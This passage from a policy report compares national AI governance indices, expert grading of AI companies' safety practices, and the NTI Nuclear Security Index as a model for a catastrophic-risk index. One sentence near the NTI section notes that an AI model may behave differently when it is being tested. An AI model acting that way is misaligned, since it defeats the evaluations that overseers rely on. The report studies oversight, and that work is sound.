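| Oxford Insights 2025, overall | 88.36 (1st) | about 76.3 (8th) | Capacity to use and build AI |
| Oxford Insights 2025, Governance pillar only | 82.50 | 91.14 | Principles and rules |
| Global Index on Responsible AI 2024 | 72.81 | 35.30 | Human rights |
| Global Index on Responsible AI 2026 | 53.34 | 43.58 | Human rights, with more weight on implementation |
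| AGILE 2024 | just over 70 (1st) | 68.5 (2nd) | Development and governance |
| AGILE 2025 | 69.9 (2nd) | 70.1 (1st) | Development and governance |
| Global Index for AI Safety 2025 | 76.0 (1st) | 72.7 (3rd) | Safety institutions, laws, papers and meetings |
| Fudan's Global AI Governance Index 2026 | 77.5 (1st) | 71.4 (2nd) | Capability, responsibility, inclusiveness and sustainability |

More than half of the American lead over China on the Oxford Insights index comes from one pillar, Public Sector Adoption, on which the United States scores 92.87 and China 49.02. If China matched the American score there, its total would be about 82.8, the second highest in the world. Missing data may explain some of that gap. Iida and colleagues say outsiders have little access to data on how China deploys AI, and that China's rank probably understates its abilities.

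On Governance alone, China ranks 10th and the United States 27th, behind Vietnam, Argentina and the Philippines. China's binding rules on generative AI probably help it, while American federal policy has moved towards deregulation. Stanford's count of AI laws puts the United States ahead of China because it leaves out rules that Chinese ministries issue.

An index based on human rights puts the United States ahead of China. Its first edition adjusted scores for freedom of expression, which would lower China's. The American lead shrank from 37.5 points in that edition to 9.8 in the second, perhaps only because the method changed.

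China and the United States swapped places on AGILE by a small margin. The first edition, reported in Asia News Network's *AI index ranking reflects China’s strength in AI governance* (2024), had the United States ahead, while in 2025 China led by 0.2 points. Zeng and colleagues attribute the American fall mainly to the repeal of the Biden administration's AI order. The repeal lowered the US score on a single indicator, comprehensive AI law. If that indicator fell from full marks to half marks, and indicators count equally within each dimension, the repeal lowered the overall US score by about 0.6 points, more than China's lead.

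On the Global Index for AI Safety, the 3.3-point gap would be about 20 points without the credit for China's network of institutions.

### Fudan's four dimensions

The full Chinese-language report from Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, *全球人工智能治理指数（2026）* (2026), sets out 37 indicators under the index's four equal dimensions:

- **Capability** covers supercomputers, data centres, models, research papers and data.
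- **Responsibility** covers work on international standards and initiatives, joint papers with researchers in poorer countries, AI incidents and the maturity of governance.
- **Inclusiveness** covers open-weight models, running costs, the number of languages a country's models support, the share of women among researchers, and aid for digital infrastructure in poorer countries.
- **Sustainability** covers renewable energy, investment, patents, skills and public trust in AI.

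The United States scores 95.9 for capability, and China scores slightly under 78. Their responsibility scores are nearly equal, at 77.2 for the United States and 78.0 for China. China ranks first in the world for inclusiveness, with 75.1 against 60.4 for the United States, partly because its developers release many open-weight models and it lends and gives large amounts for digital infrastructure abroad.

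The American lead of 6.1 points therefore depends heavily on the choice of dimensions. It would grow to 13 points without inclusiveness and shrink to about 2 points or less without capability.

Some of these indicators are irrelevant to catastrophic risk, and higher scores on others may reflect greater risk. The supply of open-weight models and the openness of their licences together make up about 4% of the total, about the same as the maturity of government oversight, for which the Fudan team reuses the Governance score from Oxford Insights. A country could therefore offset a fall in oversight by releasing more open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw once they are out. None of the 37 indicators measures whether an authority can inspect, test or stop a frontier developer.

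### Whether publishers favour their own countries

Only one of the four Chinese-made results in the table puts China first, by 0.2 points, so the rankings offer little evidence that Chinese publishers favour their own country. The Fudan index puts the United States first, although China Daily reports that China's central government and Shanghai's city government back the centre that made it.

Publishers elsewhere don't consistently rank their own countries first either. Oxford Insights and Tortoise, both British, rank the United Kingdom third and fourth respectively. The Global Index on Responsible AI comes from South Africa, but Nigeria leads its African ranking. Stanford puts the United States first by a wide margin, but the 2025 edition from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, also American, put Canada, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom at the top.

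*States help buoy US's ranking in global AI policy index* (Whitford, 2026) reported that the United States ranked in the middle in an annual report on democratic and rights-based AI policy, and that state laws may have kept it from falling further. An index that scores only the federal government would not count those laws.

A publisher could also favour a country earlier, when deciding what to count. The Fudan report says that its framework closely matches China's ideas about AI governance, and that existing indices emphasise capability partly because rich countries are strong in it. Both points seem fair. An index of global governance can reasonably count aid to poorer countries, which helps China, and an index of AI activity can reasonably count private investment, which helps the United States. Neither choice shows bad faith, but readers can't see the effect of either from the final rank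 alone.

A proper test would compare how publishers from different countries score the same governments on the same questions, but the publishers of these indices ask different questions.

### Different subjects or plain error

Norway ranks first of 135 countries on the 2026 Global Index on Responsible AI and 28th of 40 on the Global Index for AI Safety. Both rankings can be right because the indices measure different things. The first is about rights policy, while the second rewards countries for having a national AI safety institution, and its builders credited Norway with none. Norway also has no frontier developer for them to grade, and a country of under six million people can't be expected to publish as many safety papers as China.

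If the six pillars have equal weight, credit for an institution would lift Norway to about 13th. Argentina received that credit for a police unit, so a rise that large might indicate little about Norway's safety. Neither rank shows how Norway would cope with a catastrophe. Norway's Resilience score from Oxford Insights, 77.5, is more relevant to that question and is close to the US score.

Differences in subject don't explain all of the disagreement. Levy Yeyati also correlated the parts of indices that have similar names, which should reduce those differences. Scores for innovation and research from six indices had an average correlation of 0.58. The average for governance is 0.54, using one score each from Tortoise, Oxford Insights, the IMF, AGILE and the Global Index on Responsible AI. The governance correlations range from 0.85 between Oxford Insights and the IMF to 0.15 between Oxford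 Insights and AGILE's pillar on strategies, laws and other instruments.

A correlation of 0.15 between two measures of AI governance is a reason for caution about treating either as the definitive measure. The low correlation could mean that one or both teams made mistakes, or that they used the same name for different things. To isolate error, two teams would have to answer the same question about the same country at the same time.

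Agreement between indices can also mislead. A country's income and whether it is in Latin America and the Caribbean together account for 39% of the variation in Oxford Insights scores and 43% in the IMF's, so part of the 0.93 correlation between the two probably reflects wealth. Some indices also share data. AGILE and the Fudan index both use Stanford's figures for private AI investment and the OECD's incident monitor. If Stanford underestimated investment in China, the same mistake would lower China's score on all three indices, and they would seem to confirm one another.

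The United States is in the top five on all seven indices that Levy Yeyati compared. This is good evidence that it has a strong AI industry and a capable state, but not that an American official could halt a dangerous training run, because none of the seven is known to have an indicator for that.

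## Expert panels that grade AI companies

National AI indices mostly turn data into scores by formula, even when researchers collect the data by hand. A publisher can instead give experts a file of evidence and ask them for a grade. The Future of Life Institute does this twice a year for AI companies, and the Beijing group behind the Global Index for AI Safety has used some of those grades to score countries. A panel could also grade governments directly, though some parts of the method would transfer better than others.

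### How the panel reaches a grade

The Summer 2026 edition of the institute's AI Safety Index covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, research papers, safety benchmarks and news reports. They also sent all nine companies a 35-question survey about things companies rarely publish, such as their financial ties to outside testers, and five answered.

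The staff then put the evidence on each company side by side in grading sheets and gave the sheets to seven outside reviewers. A reviewer gives each company one letter grade for a whole domain and decides how much each indicator in it should count. The sheets describe what each grade means. For governance, an A requires clear, enforceable accountability at all levels, and an F means the company has no credible accountability framework. Not every reviewer grades every domain. The Future of Life Institute averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averages the six domain grades with equal weight.

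| Company | Score (A = 4.0) | Overall grade | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Answered survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | D | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D- | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | F | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | F | No |
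| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | No |

No company scored above a D+ for existential safety, which covers plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The reviewers found that even the top three had "no explicit safety strategy". They ranked those three above the rest because of their research and their support of outside researchers.

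Like the averages in national indices, the overall score can hide a failure in one area. If Anthropic had scored zero for existential safety, its total would have dropped to about 2.4, which is still a C+ and enough for first place.

The letter grades also depend on how scores are rounded. The institute seems to round each score down, so xAI's 0.65 is an F because a D- starts at 0.7. If it rounded to the nearest letter, xAI and DeepSeek would both get a D-, and only Mistral would fail. The institute's finding that the United States, China and Europe each have one failing company would no longer hold.

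The reviewers' sharpest criticism was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development if their models approached dangerous thresholds. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". Anthropic still got the best grade for safety frameworks because the reviewers judged its framework the most detailed. A pledge to pause might matter more in an emergency than a detailed framework, but a single letter grade for the domain can't show that.

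### How far to trust the grades

The grades depend heavily on what companies disclose. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims or assess how much they invest in protecting model weights from theft. The five companies that answered the survey rank above all four that didn't. This is probably both because careful companies are more willing to answer and because companies lose marks for not answering. Answering the survey is itself one of the 37 indicators.

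Small gaps between companies mean little with only seven reviewers. If four of them graded a domain and one raised Alibaba Cloud's grade from D to D+, the company's overall score would rise by about 0.01, enough to close the gap with Z.ai. Almost no change of reviewer would eliminate the gap of 2.33 between Anthropic and Mistral.

The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C means the reviewers agreed or split between A and F. Confidentiality may help reviewers be frank about powerful companies. But it also prevents outsiders from correcting for strict or lenient reviewers, since statistical models for combining experts' ratings need the individual ratings.

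The publisher, the Future of Life Institute, is also an advocate and launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in February 2026. One of its indicators records whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and controllable. This measures a company's policy views more than its safety practices. The panel includes several prominent researchers and advocates who share serious concerns about advanced AI, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

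A panel with more sceptics might have given higher grades for existential safety. Sceptics would find it harder to dispute that Mistral has published no safety framework, so the publisher's views are a bigger problem in some domains than in others. There is also little sign that the institute favours its supporters. Elon Musk was an early supporter, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported, and his company xAI received a failing grade.

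One reviewer, Yi Zeng, also leads the Global Index for AI Safety. His 2026 grades can't have affected that index, which used earlier grades. But if his team published a second edition using the new grades, he would have helped set both the company grades and the country scores built on them. Individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't check whether he grades Chinese companies differently than the other reviewers do. They also can't check whether the other reviewers, most of whom work at universities in North America or Britain, grade American companies differently than he does.

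### SaferAI's finer criteria

The non-profit SaferAI leaves less to each reviewer's discretion. Its paper *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) rates the published frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company and criterion, it gives a score from 0% to 100%, the passages behind the score, the reasoning and a suggested improvement. A company that "may consider" pausing development scores lower than one that commits to pausing.

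Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and the Canadian company Cohere came last with 8%. SaferAI has since updated its ratings, in July 2026.

The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators for its safety frameworks domain, but its own panel assigns the grades. The panel gave Anthropic a B-, or at least 2.7 out of 4. Anthropic had rewritten its framework between the two assessments, but the gap between 34% and a B- probably has more to do with the standard used, since Stelling and colleagues compared the documents with what high-risk industries do after decades of practice. Someone grading governments would also have to choose whether to give top marks to the best AI regulator that exists today or only to one as strong as a good nuclear regulator.

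They also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion. It was 51%, almost three times the median. A similar figure for governments would show how much a country could improve by copying rules that other countries already have.

Ratings with finer criteria still depend on companies' documents. SaferAI put Meta one point above Google DeepMind because Meta's written commitments were more explicit, while the Future of Life Institute's panel, which also looks at practice, put Google DeepMind well ahead. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card after committing to share evaluation results. They also disclose that SaferAI contributed to the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

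SaferAI's ranking leaves out Mistral because the company hadn't published the safety framework it promised at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, so there was nothing to rate. A country index that left out governments with nothing to rate would also miss some of the worst performers.

### Why company grades don't add up to a country grade

Company grades are not a reliable measure of national oversight. The European Union has the most developed AI law in the world, yet its leading AI company ranked last.

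Mistral blames the index's method, telling Axios that it penalises open models, whose business customers can build in the safety controls they need. The complaint has some merit. One indicator covers whether a company prevents users from removing safeguards by fine-tuning (further training). Preventing this is very hard once anyone can download the weights. But open developers benefit from another indicator, which credits companies for letting users run a model privately.

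The benchmark results are harder to dismiss, because outsiders can run these tests without a company's cooperation. On one set of 5,694 prompts that a model ought to refuse, Mistral's model refused 40%, and the next-lowest model refused 77%. The highest rate was 94%, for the model from Z.ai, which, like Mistral, releases its frontier model's weights. Someone planning an attack would leave out the controls that customers can add to Mistral's model.

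Mistral probably lost marks for its silence too. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, complained that the company had ignored many approaches, according to eNCA's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns*. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report*, a separate assessment of openness, gave the company zero for information about how it crawls the web for training data.

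The low grade seems largely deserved, but it applies to Mistral rather than to France. Averaging the scores by home country would give the United States 1.73 (counting Google DeepMind as British), China 0.74 and France 0.33. Anthropic and xAI operate under the same federal law, yet their scores are two full grade points apart. If xAI moved abroad, the American average would rise to 2.09 without any government action. An average also hides the score of the weakest developer, which may be the one most likely to cause a disaster.

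National law affects some of the grades. Chinese companies must label AI-generated content, and the Future of Life Institute attributes the ratings of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud largely to China's regulatory environment. An index that scored both a country's laws and its companies could therefore count the same rule twice.

Defenders of the EU can reasonably reply that law takes time to change what companies do. When the institute stopped collecting evidence in June 2026, it described European compliance deadlines as still ahead. If later editions find that Mistral published a framework and better test results once regulators started enforcing the rules, its 2026 grade will look like the result of a delay. The panel may also not see some of Mistral's compliance, because companies that sign the EU's code of practice send their frameworks to the European Commission's AI Office.

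Even so, the grades of European companies might be a poor measure of European law's effects, because the Act also applies to foreign companies that offer their models in the EU. As deadlines neared in Europe and in several American states, five companies based outside the EU published or updated fuller frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. If European law contributed to those changes, it raised the grades of American and British companies.

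### What a panel for governments could borrow

The panels' absolute standard is the most useful feature for national indices to borrow. Under min-max scaling, Anthropic and OpenAI would score close to 100 for existential safety with a D+, whereas a panel using an absolute standard can fail everyone. A government might get an A for its power to stop a developer if an authority can halt a training run and has rehearsed doing so, a C if the authority can act only after a model's release, and an F if nobody has the power.

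Published grading sheets would also help, particularly if they covered written rules separately from how those rules are used. The company sheets do this for whistleblowing. Meta's written policy scores 4.7 out of 10, not far behind Anthropic's 5.7. The next sheet covers Meta's conduct, including the $50,000 fine a former director faces each time she breaks a non-disparagement agreement, and reviewers marked Meta down. A sheet on a government could list a regulator's legal powers beside the number of times it has used them. A reviewer who read the list of functions of Argentina's police unit would probably not count it as an AI safety institute.

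Companies can add evidence through the survey, and the Future of Life Institute publishes their answers, but its method gives them no chance to contest a draft grade. Mistral made its case to journalists after it was graded. A panel grading governments could send each government its sheet to correct, print any objections beside the grade, and still let the reviewers decide the grade.

A separate domain for extreme risk would be worth keeping too. The panel's poor opinion of every company's plans is easy to find because it has its own row on the scorecard. The publisher could also keep good marks elsewhere from hiding a failure by limiting any country with an F for extreme risk to an overall grade of D.

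### What would be harder with governments

Companies keep trade secrets, but governments can classify whole programmes. A panel that used only public documents might give the same F to a government with excellent secret testing and a government with none. Reviewers with security clearance could see more, but the publisher couldn't print their evidence, and readers would lose their best way to check the grades. The publisher could partly solve this by reporting how much the panel could see, separately from the grade.

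Power is more divided in a state than in a company. The reviewers criticised Google DeepMind because it was unclear which internal body could halt a deployment without its executives' agreement. In the United States, federal export controls, a federal testing centre and California's law on frontier developers each provide part of the oversight. According to eNCA, the US government lifted its June restriction on Anthropic's newest models after less than three weeks. A panel would have to decide whether a short-lived order about foreign access shows that the state can stop a dangerous model. It would also have to decide how much credit to give France for powers that the European Commission holds. Grading each power separately and naming who holds it would be fairer than giving the government a single grade.

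Many governments probably wouldn't answer a panel's survey. Germany and the United States skipped the OECD's 2025 survey on digital government, which asked about much less sensitive matters. If a panel gave failing grades to governments that didn't answer, it would confuse secrecy with weakness. If it left them out, it could exclude the countries where frontier AI is built.

Choosing the reviewers might be the hardest part of grading governments this way. Governments that already suspect frontier safety is a way to keep them out of the industry would have little reason to accept grades from seven people who mostly work in North America and Britain. Such a panel could also misread other countries' legal systems. The Future of Life Institute briefs its reviewers on Chinese regulation because Chinese companies rely more on state rules and less on voluntary promises. A panel grading governments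 would need similar help with dozens of legal systems.

The panel would also need former regulators, administrative lawyers and people who doubt that loss of control is likely. Its members would disagree about how dangerous frontier AI is, but they could still agree on whether an official has the legal power to stop a training run.

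## The NTI Nuclear Security Index as a precedent

Since 2012, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, has scored governments on nuclear security, largely by what their laws require. Its Nuclear Security Index covers the theft of material usable in a bomb and the sabotage of nuclear facilities. Such events are rare but could kill many people, and governments keep much of their nuclear security secret. A catastrophic-risk index for AI would face the same difficulties, and NTI has had seven editions to work on them, the latest in September 2026.

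### How NTI gathers its evidence

NTI's *Economist Impact Methodology* (2023) says that nuclear security is hard to observe because it has a long tradition of secrecy and governments have never agreed on numerical measures for it. NTI still wanted an objective assessment of each country, and hoped that comparison would push governments to improve. It paid for the first edition of the index with help from three American foundations.

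A sister company of *The Economist* does the research for the index. Its staff read laws, licensing conditions, official reports and news coverage, and governments can then correct the results. For the 2023 edition, NTI sent preliminary scores to all 49 governments with weapons-usable material or nuclear facilities. Officials had three and a half months to accept each answer or propose and justify another.

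Only 26 countries replied to NTI's invitation to submit corrections. Britain was the only nuclear-armed state among them, so the United States, Russia, China and France submitted no official corrections. Of the 22 countries with weapons-usable material, 10 replied, whereas NTI had reported that more than half took part in earlier editions. The same pattern might occur with an AI index that invited corrections.

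For the 2026 edition, NTI lists 14 people on its International Panel of Experts, who advise in a personal capacity. They include the director of a South Korean nuclear security academy, a vice-president of Canada's state nuclear company and the nuclear security officer for Nigeria's national security adviser. The panel is broader than the group of seven reviewers who grade AI companies for the Future of Life Institute, but it advises on the framework, and the researchers score the countries.

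### Separate rankings for countries that hold the material

NTI's main design choice is to avoid ranking every country on one list.

| Ranking | Countries and areas in 2026 | Who is in it | Categories | Detailed items in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft: Secure Materials | 22 | Countries with at least 1 kg of weapons-usable material | All five | 74 |
| Theft: Support Global Efforts | 154 | Everyone else | Last three | 29 |
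| Sabotage: Protect Facilities | 48 | Places with power reactors, larger research reactors and some other facilities | All five | 67 |

The five categories, which other index builders would call pillars, are:

- **Quantities and Sites**: how much material a country has, how many sites hold it, how often it travels, and whether the stockpile is growing. The sabotage ranking leaves out the quantity.
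- **Security and Control Measures**: guards, record-keeping, staff vetting, cybersecurity and emergency response.
- **Global Norms**: treaties, voluntary commitments and openness towards other countries.
- **Domestic Commitments and Capacity**: laws that carry out those treaties, and an independent regulator.
- **Risk Environment**: political stability, corruption, armed conflict and terrorism.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, treats 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb. NTI's threshold of 1 kg is well below both, so a country can be on the list of 22 countries without having enough material for one weapon.

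Countries below the threshold still matter because thieves could hide material there or carry it through. Their treaties and political stability are therefore relevant, but they have no store to guard. A single ranking that scored how well countries guard their stores would have to give Peru either zero or full marks. The Beijing group's AI safety index has this problem on existential safety, where China and Peru tie at zero.

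Separate rankings also make changes in the important countries easier to see. If two countries fall from 60 to 0, an average across 195 countries drops by only about 0.6 points, but an average across 22 drops by about 5.5. Even an average or median of the 22 gives Russia and the United States far less weight than their stockpiles would suggest, since NTI (2026) reports that the two hold 79% of the world's weapons-usable material.

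### Turning a yes or no into a score

Researchers look for a rule, such as a requirement that nuclear sites have protection against cyberattack. If they find one, the country gets a point, and if they don't, it gets none. They add up the points for each indicator, divide by the number available and multiply by 100. Some items offer more than one point where a yes or no would be too crude. These are four indicators from the 2023 theft ranking:

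| Indicator | Items and points | Total points |
|---|---|---|
| On-site physical protection | Mandatory protection (1), on-site security reviews (1), an official description of the attackers that a site must be able to repel (1), tests and assessments (2) | 5 |
| Insider threat prevention | Staff vetting (3), how often it happens (3), duty to report (1), surveillance (2), awareness programme (2) | 11 |
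| International legal commitments | Convention on protecting nuclear material (2), its 2005 amendment (1), nuclear terrorism convention (2), IAEA safeguards agreement (2) | 7 |
| Independent regulatory agency | Whether the country has one (1) | 1 |

A country that earns the first three points for physical protection but has no rule on testing scores 3 out of 5, or 60. A strong testing rule would raise its score to 100. A country that has every measure against insider threats except a requirement that staff report suspicious behaviour scores 10 out of 11, or 91. One that has joined every treaty on the list except the 2005 amendment scores 86. The regulator indicator is scored either 0 or 100. A single point can therefore change an indicator's score by 9 or by 100, depending on how many other items the indicator contains.

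Unlike min-max scaling, this method scores each country independently of the others. If no country required tests, all of them would lose the points. A score of 100 means only that a country met every criterion on NTI's list, and NTI warns against reading it as perfect security.

NTI prefers yes-or-no items because a second team of researchers would probably reach the same answers.

The overall score is a weighted sum of the category scores. NTI bases the weights on input from its expert panel and uses different weights in each ranking, because security priorities differ between countries with and without material. Users can change the weights in a spreadsheet. Because the scores are added together, a good treaty record can still offset poorly guarded stores in the total.

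### How the scores have changed

NTI revises its framework for each edition and then rescores earlier editions under the new rules, using the information available at the time. Readers can therefore compare a country's scores across editions, which they can't do with Stanford's counts of AI laws.

| Edition | Countries with at least 1 kg | What NTI reported |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 32 | First edition |
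| 2014 | 25 | Seven countries had removed all or most of their material |
| 2016 | 24 | First edition with a sabotage ranking |
| 2018 | 22 | Substantial improvement in rules since 2012 |
| 2020 | 22 | Progress had slowed |
| 2023 | 22 | Median score of these countries fell by 2.5 points, the first fall |
| 2026 | 22 | Sharp falls for the United States and Russia |

Holgate's (2020) description of 2012 to 2018, in *The 2020 NTI Nuclear Security Index*, concerns national regulation and international agreements. The danger itself seems to have grown in many places over part of that period. The Center for Public Integrity's *Nuclear Waste* (2018) reported that NTI, in its 2018 edition, judged 54 countries to be at higher risk of theft or sabotage than in 2016. In the 2023 edition, NTI found that eight countries, including France, Britain, Russia and North Korea, had increased their stockpiles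 in three years.

The drop in the US score in 2026 was the largest for any country between two editions. NTI attributes it mainly to the weakened independence of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates the country's civilian nuclear power. Russia's score fell mostly because the country suspended international cooperation and produced more weapons-usable material.

E&E News' *How the NRC lost its independence* and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* separately reported the American change, though the Union campaigns for stricter nuclear safety. The Arms Control Association's *Sustaining Nuclear Security in an Evolving World* also describes declining progress worldwide, but it is weaker as independent support because it cites NTI's own 2020 and 2023 editions.

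The index therefore picked up a major reversal in a powerful country, whereas Stanford's count of American federal AI regulations had barely registered one.

### Whether governments acted on it

Ten countries removed all or most of their weapons-usable material between 2012 and 2018, which reduced the number of places a thief could target. But seven of them did so before the index's second edition appeared in January 2014, and some of those removals were probably under way before NTI had ranked any countries.

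Governments also had another reason to act. World leaders held a series of Nuclear Security Summits between 2010 and 2016, and The Foreign Service Journal (2026) reports that membership of a convention against nuclear theft and sabotage more than tripled in that period. NTI tried to work through the summits. At the 2014 launch, Rohlfing (2014), in *Remarks by Joan Rohlfing*, urged leaders to use the next two to create a shared system for securing dangerous materials. This makes the two influences hard to separate, but the timing favours the summits. Progress slowed after they ended, even though NTI kept publishing its rankings. (The easiest improvements may also have come first.)

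The evidence that governments pay attention is clearer. A British government department co-hosted the 2026 launch at the IAEA's annual conference, and NTI's *Agenda for a New Era of Leadership* (2026) lists senior nuclear officials from Senegal and Jordan among the speakers. In the Emirates, The National's *UAE ranks fourth globally for nuclear facility protection* (2026) reported the country's rise in the rankings. Such attention could lead to better rules, but a government can also enjoy a good rank without changing anything.

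### Three objections and NTI's replies

The index mostly measures written rules, which can differ from what guards do. NTI (2026) writes that 33 of the 50 countries and areas with material or facilities "conduct" joint exercises between a site's own guards and outside forces such as the police. But its explanation is about which countries require exercises, and it lists France among those that don't. French guards and police may well train together without a public rule requiring it.

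A country can also have strong rules and weak protection. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it’s September 10, 2001* recounts that 27 of the 57 American plants tested by 1998 failed mock attacks. The United States had security requirements then, so researchers who looked only for rules would have given it points.

NTI replies that it can't assess individual sites, because the details are too sensitive. It assumes instead that a country with the right laws is more likely to have sound security at each site. That is plausible, but testing it would take inspection results from many countries, like the American ones that the NRC summarises each year in its *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*. The 2026 edition of the index gives extra credit to countries that require regular tests of security plans,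 though the value of a test depends heavily on who runs it. The Union of Concerned Scientists objects that the NRC has voted to let plant operators run the mock attacks while its own inspectors only watch, but a researcher might still record that the United States requires tests.

Secrecy causes a different problem. Israel and North Korea publish no nuclear security regulations. When a government is secretive and doesn't answer questions, researchers use expert judgement or a proxy, or give it a zero. Where soldiers guard the material, for example, researchers have used the sophistication of the country's armed forces as a proxy. NTI defends low scores for secrecy by arguing that other countries can have less confidence in protection they know nothing about.

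This reply works if the score measures how much a government reassures the world, but less well for a reader who wants to know how safe the material is, since Israel's stores could be among the best guarded anywhere. NTI also scores openness separately, through items such as published regulations and annual reports, so a secretive country can lose points twice.

The last objection is that nuclear-armed states can score well despite their arsenals. The Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Vol. 20 No. 2* reported high scores for the United States, Britain and France in the 2016 edition. NTI answers that the index doesn't cover disarmament or the spread of nuclear weapons. Arsenals still affect the score somewhat, because countries lose points for holding more nuclear material and for adding to it, but not for threatening to use their weapons. By contrast, Hiroshima Prefecture's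 *Hiroshima Report 2026* awards up to 22 points for reducing nuclear weapons and deducts points from states that rely on them for their security.

NTI's narrower scope seems reasonable, since stolen plutonium is dangerous whatever its owner meant to do with it. But a high rank for "nuclear security" doesn't indicate a low risk of nuclear war. An AI index could similarly give a high rank to a government that guards its military models carefully but uses them recklessly.

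### How far the design carries over to AI

The separate rankings would transfer best to an AI index. Countries with frontier developers could be scored on every question, including whether an authority can inspect and stop those developers, and the rest only on response and international cooperation. Benin, which has no frontier laboratories, would then no longer lose points for not inspecting them. The first group would probably have fewer than six countries, so their ranks would mean little, but NTI's scoring against fixed criteria works for a group of any size. A further ranking could cover countries that host large data centres but no frontier developer, much as NTI's sabotage ranking includes 28 places that hold less than 1 kg of weapons-usable material.

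Deciding which countries belong in which group would be harder. A country that ships its last kilogram of uranium abroad no longer has any. But a model's weights are a file, and someone who steals them leaves the original in place, so an inventory wouldn't reveal the loss. NTI's indicator for control and accounting offers 10 points for items such as measurement methods and inventory records. Most of it has no obvious equivalent for AI, where records of who had access to the file would be more useful. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, every country effectively has them. It would therefore make more sense to group countries by where developers train their models, or by computing power as a rough counterpart to fissile material, than by who has a copy.

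The threshold would also keep moving, because the frontier advances with each better model, whereas the IAEA's 8 kg figure for plutonium doesn't depend on how much anyone else has. A country could drop out of the top group because its companies had fallen behind, even though their models were as dangerous as before.

NTI can also draw on international guidance in Information Circular 225, the IAEA's benchmark document on physical protection. The document is due for revision, but it gives researchers a starting point for what a good rule contains. AI has no equally settled guidance on which tests for dangerous abilities are good enough or what result should block a release. A yes-or-no item on testing before release might give the same mark to a demanding test and a trivial one.

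Some items in the NTI index depend less on technical standards. NTI says insiders have played a part in nearly all documented cases of nuclear theft or sabotage, yet only 26 of the 50 countries and areas require staff at nuclear facilities to report suspicious activity. An employee with access to unreleased model weights poses a similar danger, and researchers could already check whether a country's AI law requires such reporting. They could also check whether its AI regulator is independent of the government and the industry, the item that mattered most to the US score in the 2026 NTI index.

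Even a good copy of NTI's index would cover only part of the catastrophic risk from AI. The index covers theft of nuclear material and attacks on nuclear sites, but not accidents. Its methods are therefore a better guide to protecting model weights from theft than to preventing a developer from releasing a dangerous model or losing control of one. A law that requires testing is also weaker evidence of safety for an AI model than for a store of plutonium, because a model, unlike plutonium, may behave differently when it is being tested.

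## Whether country scores predict disasters and change governments

In October 2019, NTI, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit published the first Global Health Security Index, which scores 195 countries on how well they could prevent, detect and respond to an epidemic. The United States came first with 83.5 out of 100, and the United Kingdom second with 77.9. COVID-19 appeared about two months later and soon reached almost every country on the list. Researchers could then compare the preparedness scores with how countries fared in a real catastrophe, and no AI index has been tested this way.

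### The early studies

Several early studies suggested that the scores either did not predict how well countries would perform or predicted it in the wrong direction. *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* (Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues, 2020) compared 36 OECD members on 15 May 2020. It ranked each country on cases per million, deaths per million, tests per thousand and recovery rate, then averaged the four ranks. New Zealand, 35th on the index, came first. The United States came 32nd, the United Kingdom came 35th, and the Netherlands, third on the index, came last. The rank correlation between index scores and performance was −0.41, so countries with higher scores tended to do worse.

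The measure of performance was crude, though. Recovery rates made up a quarter of it, and the published rates range from under 1% in the United Kingdom, Spain, Norway and the Netherlands to an impossible 124% in New Zealand. The very low rates probably mean those governments hardly recorded recoveries.

Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, tracked COVID-19 deaths until 1 July 2020. Countries with higher scores tended to have more deaths per million (a correlation of 0.31). When the model included other country characteristics, the score no longer predicted deaths, but the share of the population aged 65 or over did. Each extra percentage point was associated with a death rate about 10% higher. High-scoring countries are mostly rich and have older populations, so a simple comparison of death rates is biased against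 them.

The result also depended on when the comparison was made. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, looked at major EU countries and the United Kingdom. In spring 2020, countries with higher scores tended to have higher death rates, with a correlation of 0.52. There was no correlation by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, so higher-scoring countries tended to have lower death rates.

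### Correcting for age and missing deaths

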